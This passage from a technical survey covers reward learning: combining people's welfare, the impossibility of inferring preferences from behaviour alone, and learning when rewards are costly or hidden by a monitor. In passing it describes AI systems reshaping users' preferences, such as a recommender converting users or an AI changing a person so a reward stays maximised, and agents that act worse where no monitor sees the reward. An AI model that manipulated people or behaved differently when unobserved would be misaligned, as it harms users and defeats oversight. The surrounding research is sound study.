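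Learning the welfare function from a policy maker's decisions would show which rule they had been following, not whether that rule was good. The method would learn a very high p from an official who always sided with the best-off. It therefore replaces the question of how to weigh people's interests with the question of whose decisions to imitate.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explicitly separates the statistical problem of learning people's rewards from the ethical problem of choosing a rule to combine them. In its example, half of a population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. If a researcher pools everyone's comparisons, every pair of options ties, and a reward model fitted to the pool can't identify B as the compromise. Learning each group's rewards separately solves this statistical problem.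 The researcher must still choose a rule, because Nash and egalitarian welfare both select B, while the average reward is 1/2 for all three options.

Even when the rewards are given, Zhong and colleagues assume who the parties are, how much weight each one has and which preferences are admissible. In a family planning its meals, for example, someone would still have to decide whether a grown-up son who eats at home twice a month should have a full vote on the menu, and whether anyone's wish to see a sibling go hungry should count at all. An oracle can report that such a wish exists and how strong it is, but not whether to include it.

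The choice of units matters here too. If the second person's scores double, the curry becomes (9, 2) and the stew (4, 8). The averages are now 5.5 and 6, so the stew now has higher utilitarian welfare than the curry, although nobody's ranking has changed. The stew still has the higher geometric mean, by the same ratio as before, because doubling one person's scores multiplies both results by √2. A designer who doesn't trust comparisons between people's scales might prefer p = 0 for this reason, but that is also a choice about what should count.

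### Knowing everything a person does

All of these models give the AI people's ratings. In a 2015 post, Christiano examined whether an AI could instead infer what people want from a complete record of their behaviour. In his "easy goal inference problem", the AI has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Despite the name, Christiano considered the problem wide open.

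The AI has to do better than the user. An AI that acted on a perfect model of her behaviour would buy the spinach she buys and let it rot as she does, so more accurate prediction doesn't help. The AI needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and the table doesn't label them. A simple model of error may be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

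Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) state this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner represents all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. A pair explains an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) explains π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which is enough to prove the theorem.

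Suppose that the user eats fish from Monday to Thursday and chips on Friday. Four explanations fit her behaviour equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner would produce this menu whatever she wanted.
- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for each thing she eats and 0 for anything else, and she picks the highest reward.
- She wants exactly the opposite. Her reward is −1 for each thing she eats and 0 for anything else, and she picks the lowest reward.
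- She wants to eat healthily, and her resolve fails on Fridays.

An assistant that accepted the second explanation would serve chips every Friday, while one that accepted the third would take away whatever she chose. Watching her for another ten years wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four already predict everything she will do. Mindermann and Armstrong also borrow a result from research on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

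When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Any pair of a planner p and a reward R that explains a person's policy can generate that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three explanations are close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. A program for any pair (p, R) can also be turned into one for the opposite pair (−p, −R) by adding two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who imperfectly pursues her goals from one who has the opposite goals and imperfectly acts against them.

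These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give any explanation a short description. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with evidence that human judgements of rationality are intricate and vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. Even without this conjecture, simplicity fails as a guide to the right explanation because of the minus-sign argument.

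"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that inferring what a person wants requires "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply. These are beliefs about what counts as roughly rational or as a likely goal. People often agree when they judge one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions.

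In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that an AI could assume people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and so give more weight to choices they made after long thought. A Friday decision made in ten seconds would then be weaker evidence of the user's goals than a meal plan she spent an hour on. They think this may avoid the problem that makes an appeal to simplicity fail. If it works, it does so by adding the kind of assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong call for, so it would not be a counterexample to their theorem.

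The theorem also shows how much the learner relies on the oracle assumption. Christiano's table includes what the user would say in answer to any question. If she says that the fish is worth 8, her answer is another piece of behaviour, and someone who wanted the opposite and always misreported it would say the same. The learner can treat her answer as a reward only because the designer has assumed that her answers are correct. For a human oracle, this assumption is normative rather than purely technical, and no number of her answers can confirm it.

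### Is there a true reward to ask about?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single true reward underlies a person's changing ratings. Part of their evidence is that all eight of their objectives fail in some case, either encouraging influence that seems bad or forbidding almost everything. This is suggestive, but another objective might do better. The comparison of Bob and Diana is a stronger argument, though it shows only that the structure of the ratings can't determine the right answer. A true reward could still exist and depend on something else.

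They also argue that a true reward couldn't be found even if it existed. One way to find it would be to correct people's feedback for every bias, but this requires a model of their mistakes, which can't be inferred from their behaviour. The other would be to put people in a state of mind in which their feedback needed no correction, and nobody knows how to do that.

Yet their own model assumes access to every momentary reward function. They define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever the best available learning method would output for that person in that state. It therefore includes cravings, moods and mistaken beliefs, and falls well short of a true reward. They say the assumption strengthens their case, because the conflict remains even when the AI knows all the ratings.

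The conflict could still come from errors in the ratings, even though it can't come from ignorance of them. Suppose that converted Bob wants more conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true. An oracle that reported what he would want if he knew the facts might find no disagreement between Bob before and after his conversion. Carroll and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that people's preferences may only appear to change.

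The ethical questions that remain depend on what the oracle returns. If it returns momentary ratings, somebody has to decide which moments count. If it returns each person's considered utility, somebody has to decide how to combine them. If it returns a final verdict on whole histories, the designer has no ethical questions left to decide, because the verdict already includes the answers.

Some philosophers would defend an oracle of this last kind. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that the right evaluation is the one an ideal observer would give. Richard Brandt later summarized this observer as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.

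This standard handles Bob and Diana better than the arithmetic does. A well-informed Bob would presumably not want an AI to tell him falsehoods, and a well-informed Diana would know that she'd be glad of the exercise. The standard can give different answers in the two cases because it uses facts that their ratings leave out.

Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach these ideal states, and that Firth's observer would have to be omniscient. This rules out asking an ideal Diana, but not estimating what she would say, just as the assistant can estimate the reward of a menu nobody has cooked. Choosing which ideal Diana to estimate is harder. One calm and well-informed Diana might go for a run, and another might decide she has earned an evening on the couch and that the trainer should respect it. Choosing between them means deciding how much her health matters compared with her right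 to be left alone, which is the question the ideal observer was supposed to answer. Derek's case also shows that an AI can maximise one privileged reward function by turning the person into someone who no longer has it.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further and question whether alignment should aim at preferences at all. They say the dominant approach treats human behaviour as roughly maximising a utility function, rationality as maximising expected utility, and alignment as satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They reject all three as general accounts.

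Their most direct challenge to the oracle is that preferences are constructed. In their model, a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as health, beauty or honesty, weighs these against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on context and sometimes fails, as it may when the user compares her grandmother's lamb with a dinner that harms no animals. If the person has to give a number anyway, it may reflect a weighing that took place only because somebody asked. Even a sincere number leaves out the reasons behind it, which an AI would need to predict how the person would judge something new.

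If this is right, assuming the reward is known settles some ethical questions in advance rather than isolating them all. One of these is whether different values fit on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade different values against each other. Rating dinners from 1 to 10 is probably one such task.

For broader systems, they propose aligning each AI with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. This gives a different reason for distinguishing Bob's case from Diana's. Urging a tired client to exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, within limits the client can set, but few people would agree to a recommender system whose job included converting its users. However, the people affected may disagree about a role's standards as much as they disagree about outcomes,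 and somebody still has to decide who negotiates and what happens if they can't agree.

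## When is it worth paying to see a reward?

After someone has decided what the reward should measure, the learner must still decide how often to ask about it. Krueger and colleagues studied this problem, which they called "active reinforcement learning", in a 2016 workshop paper that they posted online in 2020. The agent earns a reward for every action but must pay a fee c to see it. A clinical trial has this structure, because a treatment helps or harms a patient whether or not anyone runs the expensive tests that measure the effect.

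Seeing a reward can also take computing time. In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2022), agents design molecules whose reward is exactly defined but takes a processor seconds to minutes to compute. At 30 seconds each, a million evaluations would take almost a year.

Krueger and colleagues begin with a bandit problem, in which the agent picks one of K actions, or "arms", in each of n rounds. They add the fee to the usual definition of regret:

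Regret_n = E[ Σ_t (μ\* − R_t + cQ_t) ]

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, R_t is the reward the agent earns in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent looks at that reward and 0 otherwise. With a fee of 2, an agent that plays the best arm for 10,000 rounds and looks every time has a regret of 20,000. An agent that never looks pays no fees, but it may play a bad arm for all 10,000 rounds without finding out.

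### One look at an unknown arm

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 0.5 every round, and arm B gives either 0.8 every round or 0.2 every round, with equal probability. Without observing any rewards, the agent expects 0.5 a round from either arm, or 50 over 100 rounds.

Suppose the agent plays B in the first round and pays to see the reward. That round still has an expected reward of 0.5. If B gives 0.8, the agent plays B for the other 99 rounds, and if B gives 0.2, it switches to A. The expected reward in each of those rounds is therefore (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, and the expected total is 0.5 + 99 × 0.65 = 64.85. Looking adds 14.85 to the expected total, so it is worthwhile at any fee below that.

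For n rounds the threshold is 0.15 × (n − 1), which is 1.35 for ten rounds and 149.85 for a thousand. Waiting lowers it, because fewer rounds are left to improve. With 100 rounds, a look in round 51 can improve only the last 49, so it is worth 7.35. The agent learns nothing in rounds when it doesn't look, so if a look isn't worth its fee now, it won't be worth it later. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to look in every round up to some point and then stop for good.

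*The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that an agent never does worse by making all its paid observations first and then committing to one arm. Given any strategy that scatters observations among unobserved rounds, the agent can simulate that strategy and carry out all its observed rounds first, in their original order. It then picks one of the strategy's unobserved actions at random and repeats it until the end. The total fees and the expected reward stay the same.

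The proof requires the reward distributions to stay fixed. Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, also consider an adversary who sets the rewards in advance and can make them different in every round. An agent that stopped observing rewards could then miss a change, so it has to keep paying for observations.

Noise makes each look less valuable. Suppose that B gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and that the probability of a 1 is 0.8 if B is the good arm and 0.2 if it is the bad one. After seeing a 1, the agent should assign an 80% probability to B being good, so B's expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After seeing a 0, B's expected reward is 0.32 and the agent should switch to A. The average expected reward in later rounds falls from 0.65 to 0.59, and the threshold for the first look falls from 14.85 to 8.91. The agent may also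 want to look more than once.

### Why regret grows faster

With noisy rewards, an agent needs roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, so halving the gap quadruples the number of observations. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent loses an average of Δ each round it plays the worse arm, so it loses about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ while finding the better one. If it instead settles on the worse arm for all n rounds, it loses nΔ. These two losses are equal when Δ = 1/√n, which is the worst case and gives a regret of about √n.

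When every observation costs c, finding the better of two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ costs about c/Δ², even if the agent loses little by playing the worse one. Playing the worse arm for all n rounds loses nΔ. The two amounts are equal when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), so the worst-case regret is about c^(1/3) n^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds and a fee of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 464, compared with √n = 100 in the ordinary problem. If the number of rounds grows by a factor of eight, the regret quadruples, while √n grows by a factor of about 2.8.

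Krueger and colleagues took the exponent 2/3 from the theory of partial monitoring, which classifies problems by how much feedback the learner gets. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no algorithm can improve on c^(1/3) n^(2/3) in the worst case. They also showed that a very simple method achieves this rate. The agent runs a suitable standard bandit algorithm, looks in each of the first m rounds and never looks again. If its loss per round after m looks is about g/√m for some constant g, its total regret is at most about

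cm + ng/√m,

which is smallest at m = (ng/2c)^(2/3). With 10,000 rounds and c = g = 1, that means 292 looks. Raising the fee to 8 cuts the number of looks to 73 and doubles the regret.

Most problems are easier than the worst case. If the gaps stay fixed while n grows, regret can grow as slowly as log n. The fee still matters, because Schur and colleagues prove that each inferior arm must add regret at least proportional to (Δ + c)/Δ² × log n, where Δ is the arm's gap and c is the fee. For a gap of 0.1, the fraction is 10 when seeing a reward is free and 210 when it costs 2.

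### Why the usual methods don't say when to look

Optimism and Thompson sampling are standard ways to choose between arms. An optimistic agent scores each arm by the highest average reward that the evidence still allows, and plays the arm with the highest score. In the first example, B might pay 0.8, so the agent plays B. Playing B and looking scores 0.8 − c, which is always less than the 0.8 for playing B without looking. The agent therefore never looks, and plays B for 100 rounds with an expected total of 50.

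Thompson sampling draws a possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and takes the best action in that world. In half the draws B's reward is 0.8 and the agent plays B, and in the other half it plays A. It never pays to see the reward, because it treats the drawn world as the truth and so has nothing to learn. Its expected total is again 50. Both methods work in ordinary bandit problems because playing an uncertain arm reveals its reward anyway.

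The agent could instead follow a one-step rule and buy another look if the value of that look alone exceeds the fee. This works in the first example but can make the agent stop too early when rewards are noisy. Suppose that the fee is 1 and that the agent's first look at the noisy arm B showed a 1, so B's expected reward is 0.68. If a second look also shows a 1, the agent will stay with B. If it shows a 0, the two results cancel out and B's expected reward falls to 0.5, the same as A's. The agent gains nothing by switching in either case, so the second look has no value on its own and the agent stops.

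A better plan is to look again, and to look a third time if the second look shows a 0. The probability of that 0 is 0.32, and the third look is then worth 97 × 0.09 = 8.73. The plan therefore gains 0.32 × 8.73 = 2.79 on average, for an expected 1.32 in fees.

An agent can in principle plan over every sequence of paid observations, but this is impractical for large problems. With K arms, n rounds and rewards of 0 or 1, Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states at around n^(2K), which is 10⁴⁸ for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

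### The mind-changing cost heuristic

Krueger and colleagues propose a shortcut that estimates how many looks it would take to change the agent's mind. It assumes that the agent keeps looking at the second-best arm until that arm's estimated average catches up with the leader's. The estimated number of looks is

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1)Δ̂ᵢ)²⌉},

where Tᵢ is the number of times the agent has observed arm i and Δ̂ᵢ is how far that arm trails the leader. The agent pays for another look only if

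c·m̂ < α × (the regret it expects if it commits to the leader now),

where α is a tuning constant. Suppose that the closest rival trails by 0.2 after nine observations. Then m̂ = 2 × (10 × 0.2)² = 8, and at a fee of 2 a change of mind would cost about 16. If α is 1 and the agent expects to lose 40 by committing now, it looks again. After nineteen observations with the same gap, m̂ is 32 and the cost is 64, so the agent commits unless it expects to lose more than that.

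They tested the heuristic on six arms that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and otherwise paid nothing. There were 10,000 rounds, and each look cost 2. Settling on the second-best arm for the whole run would lose 2,000 points, the price of a thousand looks. They compared the heuristic with a standard bandit algorithm that stopped looking after a preset number of rounds. The heuristic had slightly lower average regret and was much less sensitive to its tuning constant than the algorithm was to its stopping time. The lower sensitivity is useful because the best stopping time depends on the arms' rewards, which an agent doesn't know in advance. In other tests, with fees of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method but was more reliable across the two fees.

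Tucker and colleagues later tested it on pairs of arms and found that it commits early and picks the wrong arm much more often than their own methods. Early commitment did little harm when the gap between the arms was small or the run was short. With larger gaps and longer runs, it did worse than one of their rules, which calculates an upper bound on the agent's future regret and observes a reward only if doing so would lower that bound by more than c.

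### Rewards that every policy collects

In a Markov decision process, some rewards can't affect the agent's choices. Krueger and colleagues' "long-Y" environment is a corridor that ends in a fork. Every policy takes the agent down the corridor, so the rewards there add the same amount to every policy's total. Ideally, the agent should observe only the rewards in the two states beyond the fork.

To find out which rewards matter, they compare an agent that knows the reward of a state and action with one that has to guess it. The difference in how much the two agents earn per episode is the value of the information (VOI), and the number of looks is set to

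N(s, a) = k × E × VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left and k controls how readily the agent pays. If knowing a reward is worth 0.05 points per episode, there are 4,096 episodes left, the fee is 10 and k is 1, the agent looks about 20 times. In the corridor the informed and uninformed agents behave identically, so the value is zero and the agent never looks.

Agents that used this formula did better than the alternatives in the long-Y environment. In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward than the alternatives but did worse overall because they spent too much on looking. When the fee was high, an agent that never looked did very well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent started with optimistic beliefs about the rewards. Krueger and colleagues caution that these small experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

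The agent can also learn, without paying, how its actions move it between states. It should therefore sometimes learn these transitions first and pay to see rewards only once it knows which states it can avoid.

### Asking only what separates good policies

Lindner and colleagues built Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), a query method, around this idea in 2021. It has no explicit fee and is designed to find a good policy with as few queries as possible. IDRL uses Thompson sampling to generate candidate policies, drawing several reward functions that fit the answers so far and computing a good policy for each. It selects the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, then makes the query whose answer should reveal the most about that difference.

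In the food-gathering example, the robot has to choose between a route with the cherry and the apple and one with the cherry and the corn. The difference between their returns is

(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn.

The cherry's reward cancels out of the difference. If the robot's beliefs about the four rewards are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the cherry or the pear doesn't change that variance. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and one of the corn then reduces it to 0, so two ratings are enough to settle the choice.

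Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL with simulated oracles. In their "Corridor" tasks, a simulated robot has to move forward and stop at a goal, and a program rates short clips of its behaviour. The table gives the regret after 20 queries.

| Method | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
| Queries that reveal most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
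| IDRL, updating its candidate policies 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | About 40 hours |
| IDRL, updating them once | 7.6 | 12 | About 20 and 10 hours |

Trying to learn the whole reward function was no better than asking at random, because many queries were about parts of the corridor that didn't help improve the policy. IDRL found much better policies, even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

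The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving simulator, IDRL only slightly outperformed the method that tries to learn the whole reward. On eight standard robot-control tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random queries on a few. It also took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20. The extra time is worthwhile only if queries are expensive enough. If the 60 extra hours cost $1 each and IDRL saves 500 comparisons, it pays for itself when a comparison costs more than 12 cents.

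*Information Directed Reward Learning* also acknowledges that a reward model built for one environment may not generalise well to others. If someone removed a wall in the food-gathering example and the pear came within reach, the robot would have no information about the pear's reward. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what the learned reward has to get right, such as the ranking of behaviours in the environment where the robot will work. The learner then ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect this. Their method was up to 85% better than the leading alternative at learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses to learn next from the environment that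 should add the most information.

### Learning from demonstrations with a guarantee

IDRL was introduced without a proof that it would find a good policy within a given number of queries. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) provides such a proof for a related problem, in which the learner asks an expert for demonstrations instead of ratings. The learner chooses a state, and the expert shows what they would do from there. The expert makes mistakes but usually prefers better actions. The goal is a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

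For each state, one method estimates whether the learner's planned action is correct, nearly correct or wrong compared with each alternative. It then requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about these judgements. The method comes with a proof that, until the learner reaches its goal, some demonstration will provide at least a minimum amount of information. Because the learner's initial uncertainty is finite, it must eventually reach that goal.

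Uncertainty about the expert's next action is a poor guide to which demonstrations to request. An older method requests them where the expert's behaviour is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail" square that the agent can never leave and where every action is equally good. The expert acts at random there, so the older method requested a demonstration in the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Their own methods found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

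The guarantee is extremely loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, ε = δ = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a fairly reliable expert (β = 4), the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a 100-square grid with two possible starting squares, one version of the method reached zero regret by the fiftieth query. That version gives more weight to squares the learner's policy visits often. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did about as well as a method designed to learn the reward itself.

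When the agent could start on any square of a 64-square grid, learning about the reward and learning about the policy worked about equally well. Almost every square could matter, so there were few irrelevant rewards to ignore. The food-gathering robot, by contrast, saves half its queries because half the food on its map can't affect its choice.

### When some looks cost more than others

An expert may need seconds to check a short factual answer and hours to check a long mathematical proof. Schur and colleagues let each arm have its own fee and let similar arms have similar rewards. A meal-planning assistant could then learn about a slow-roasted lamb dish, which takes all day to cook and rate, by asking about a quick lamb stew.

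For unrelated arms, worst-case regret provably grows as n^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of the fees, up to logarithmic factors. If 49 arms cost 1 each to observe and one costs 51, the fees add up to 100. A method that treats every arm as if it had the highest fee would use a sum of 2,550, making the bound about three times as high.

Their main algorithm keeps a range of plausible rewards for each arm. It looks for arms that could still beat the current favourite, preferring cheaper ones, and stops when no possible improvement justifies the fee. In one set of simulations, the algorithm's regret hardly changed as some arms became more expensive to observe, because it learned about those arms from cheaper ones nearby. The regret of Tucker and colleagues' methods rose. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the older methods were designed for unrelated arms with equal fees and had to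 assume the highest fee throughout.

The new algorithm also did better on a problem built from power-plant data, with 16 arms and random fees between 1 and 5. Schur and colleagues have not proved that it is the best possible algorithm when arms are related. To do so, they would need to bound how much observing low-fee arms can reveal about the rewards of high-fee arms.

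## What can be learned if some rewards cannot be seen?

An agent that can observe its reward by accepting a penalty can always get feedback. A household robot may not have that option. If its owner supplies the feedback and is at work, the robot can wait until evening, move to a room with a working sensor, or carry on without feedback. Spilling water on the kitchen floor is equally bad whether or not the robot receives feedback, even if the floor dries before anyone comes home.

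### A monitor between the agent and its reward

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model this robot's problem as two linked processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP with states sᵉ, actions aᵉ and rewards rᵉ. The monitor has its own states sᵐ, actions aᵐ and rewards rᵐ, which are often costs. At each step the agent chooses an action in both, and a monitor function M determines what it sees:

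r̂ᵉ ~ M(rᵉ, sᵐ, aᵐ)

Here r̂ᵉ is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, so the environment's reward rᵉ counts even when the agent sees only ⊥.

For the robot, sᵐ could record whether the owner is home and which sensors have power. The robot can change this state through its ordinary actions, for example by knocking over a sensor. The monitor affects what the robot sees but not rᵉ itself, so the robot gains nothing by spilling water where nobody will notice.

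Active reinforcement learning, in which the agent incurs a penalty each time it asks to see the reward, is a special case. The monitor has one state and two actions. Asking gives rᵐ = −c and r̂ᵉ = rᵉ, while not asking gives rᵐ = 0 and r̂ᵉ = ⊥. The general model also allows requests that fail, penalties that vary and monitors that take several steps to switch on.

An agent that treats ⊥ as zero when it updates its estimates can come to prefer much worse behaviour. Suppose a round trip between places A and B earns −10 one way and +2 the other, while a round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1. The agent can ask to see the reward of any move for free. It should shuttle between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip instead of −8. But if it treats ⊥ as 0, it can shuttle between A and B, ask only on the +2 leg, and conclude that it is earning 2 per round trip.

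Parisi and colleagues found the same behaviour in small grids where the goal gave a reward of 1, some squares gave a penalty of 10, and monitoring gave a penalty of 0.2 per step. An agent that treated an unobserved reward (⊥) as 0 walked across the penalty squares without requesting monitoring. Another agent discarded every step with an unobserved reward. It learned only how to behave while monitored, so it kept incurring the monitoring penalty.

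The method that worked in all three grids keeps a table of the average reward seen for each environment state and action, and replaces each unseen reward (⊥) with that average. The table leaves out the monitor's state, so a square that gave a reward of −10 when observed is still counted as −10 when unobserved. With noisy rewards, an agent that always saw its reward learned up to twice as fast as one using this method.

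This method provably converges to an optimal policy if the agent explores enough and three conditions hold. The agent must be able to get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other. Each environment reward must be visible to the agent in at least some circumstances. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it passes on either the exact reward or ⊥.

### A button that the best policy never pushes

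Exploring enough is difficult when the actions that reveal rewards are themselves bad moves. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin and can push a button to turn a monitor on or off. It loses 1 point per step while the monitor is on, but sees ⊥ instead of its rewards while the monitor is off.

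The best policy is to walk right and collect the large coin with the monitor off, so the agent earns the coin's reward without seeing it. But the agent can only learn that the right-hand coin is larger by pushing the button at some point during training.

An optimistic agent never does. It starts with the same high estimate for both coins and would lower an estimate if a coin turned out to be worth less. With the monitor off, it collects the left coin and sees ⊥, which gives it no reason to change its estimate, so it returns to the left coin every time because that one is closer. Thompson sampling can fail here for the same reason it did with fees.

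Visible rewards elsewhere don't necessarily help. If each empty square has a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin, an optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

Parisi and colleagues solve the problem by separating exploration from the pursuit of reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It heads for the least-tried state-action pair whenever log t / N exceeds a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is that pair's count. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best. With a threshold of 0.1, each pair needs about 92 visits by step 10,000 and about 138 by step 1,000,000, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. Pushing the button is one of the pairs, so the agent tries it however unpromising it looks. To learn how to reach each pair, the agent only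 has to detect when it has arrived, which it can always do.

The experiments covered six exploration methods in four environments, each with five kinds of monitor. One monitor hid half of the nonzero rewards at random. Another had several experts, only one of whom was available at a time, and a third required a correct sequence of penalized actions. Only the new method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs in every combination. Optimism worked very well in deterministic environments with visible rewards, but it failed even with the random monitor.

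### Rewards that the agent can never observe

A robot whose supervisor never works evenings may never see any reward for its evening chores. Parisi and colleagues call such a problem "unsolvable" if no single policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent's observations can't rule out. The agent still has to act, and Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues argue in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that it should assume the rewards it can never see are as low as possible.

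In the paper's illustration, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. It can never observe what happens when it goes left. The rule is to take, from all the problems the agent can't distinguish from its own, the one in which every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value, and follow the best policy for that problem. The agent therefore takes the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

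This rule protects the agent from disaster but ignores how likely the disaster is. In one experiment, a snake gives −10, gold 0.1 and treasure 1. An agent that is 99% sure of finding treasure rather than a snake on the left would expect 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 from going there, but the rule would still send it to the gold for 0.1. Whether that is sensible depends on where the 99% came from, since the agent could never have checked it.

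Assuming the worst could also stop an agent from looking for rewards that it would eventually be able to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between "optimize" episodes, in which it assumes the lowest possible value for any reward it has never seen, and "observe" episodes, in which it looks for those rewards. If it has tried an action n times without seeing the reward, it sets the highest plausible chance of seeing it next time at 1 − e^(−b/n), where b controls how confident it must be before giving up. For b = 5, that chance is 63% after five attempts, 10% after 50 and 1% after 500. In their experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only as the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

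Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first bound on how long learning takes in a monitored MDP. With high probability, the algorithm is within ε of the best worst-case policy on all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. If a sensor works one time in twenty, the bound is twenty times as large as for a sensor that always works. They show in a simpler bandit problem that this dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. As a forecast the bound is far too loose, since the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵ alone is ten billion when γ is 0.99.

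In practice the algorithm learned much faster than that. One test environment, Bottleneck, contained squares that always gave a reward of −10, which the algorithm never saw. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these squares and reach the treasure, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. In that case, the algorithm needed 30% fewer steps on average if it was told in advance how the monitor worked.

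With the older method based on visit counts, the agent kept walking onto the hidden penalty squares, partly because the method started with random guesses about unseen rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues note that pessimistic guesses would eventually lead it to the right policy too. A fairer comparison uses 48 benchmarks in which the agent could eventually see every reward. The new algorithm did better in 43 of them and about equally well in the other five.

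### Guessing unseen rewards from seen ones

These algorithms treat every state separately, so a robot praised for watering a plant in the kitchen learns nothing about watering one in the bedroom. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaced the table of rewards with a neural network that can generalise from one state to another.

A simulated robot looks after eight plants in a 10 × 10 room. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for watering the floor. A learner that used a table would have to list more than 10¹⁸ states. In one experiment the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because no observation can rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still watered the plants properly on both sides and earned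 about as much on the right as on the left.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti to the unmonitored half, where watering one incurred a one-point penalty that the robot never saw. The robot's input represented an ordinary plant as 110 and a cactus as 011, so it could tell them apart. It still watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, because nothing in its feedback had indicated that the difference mattered. The same kind of generalisation had worked for the ordinary plants, and the robot could not detect that it was wrong for the cacti.

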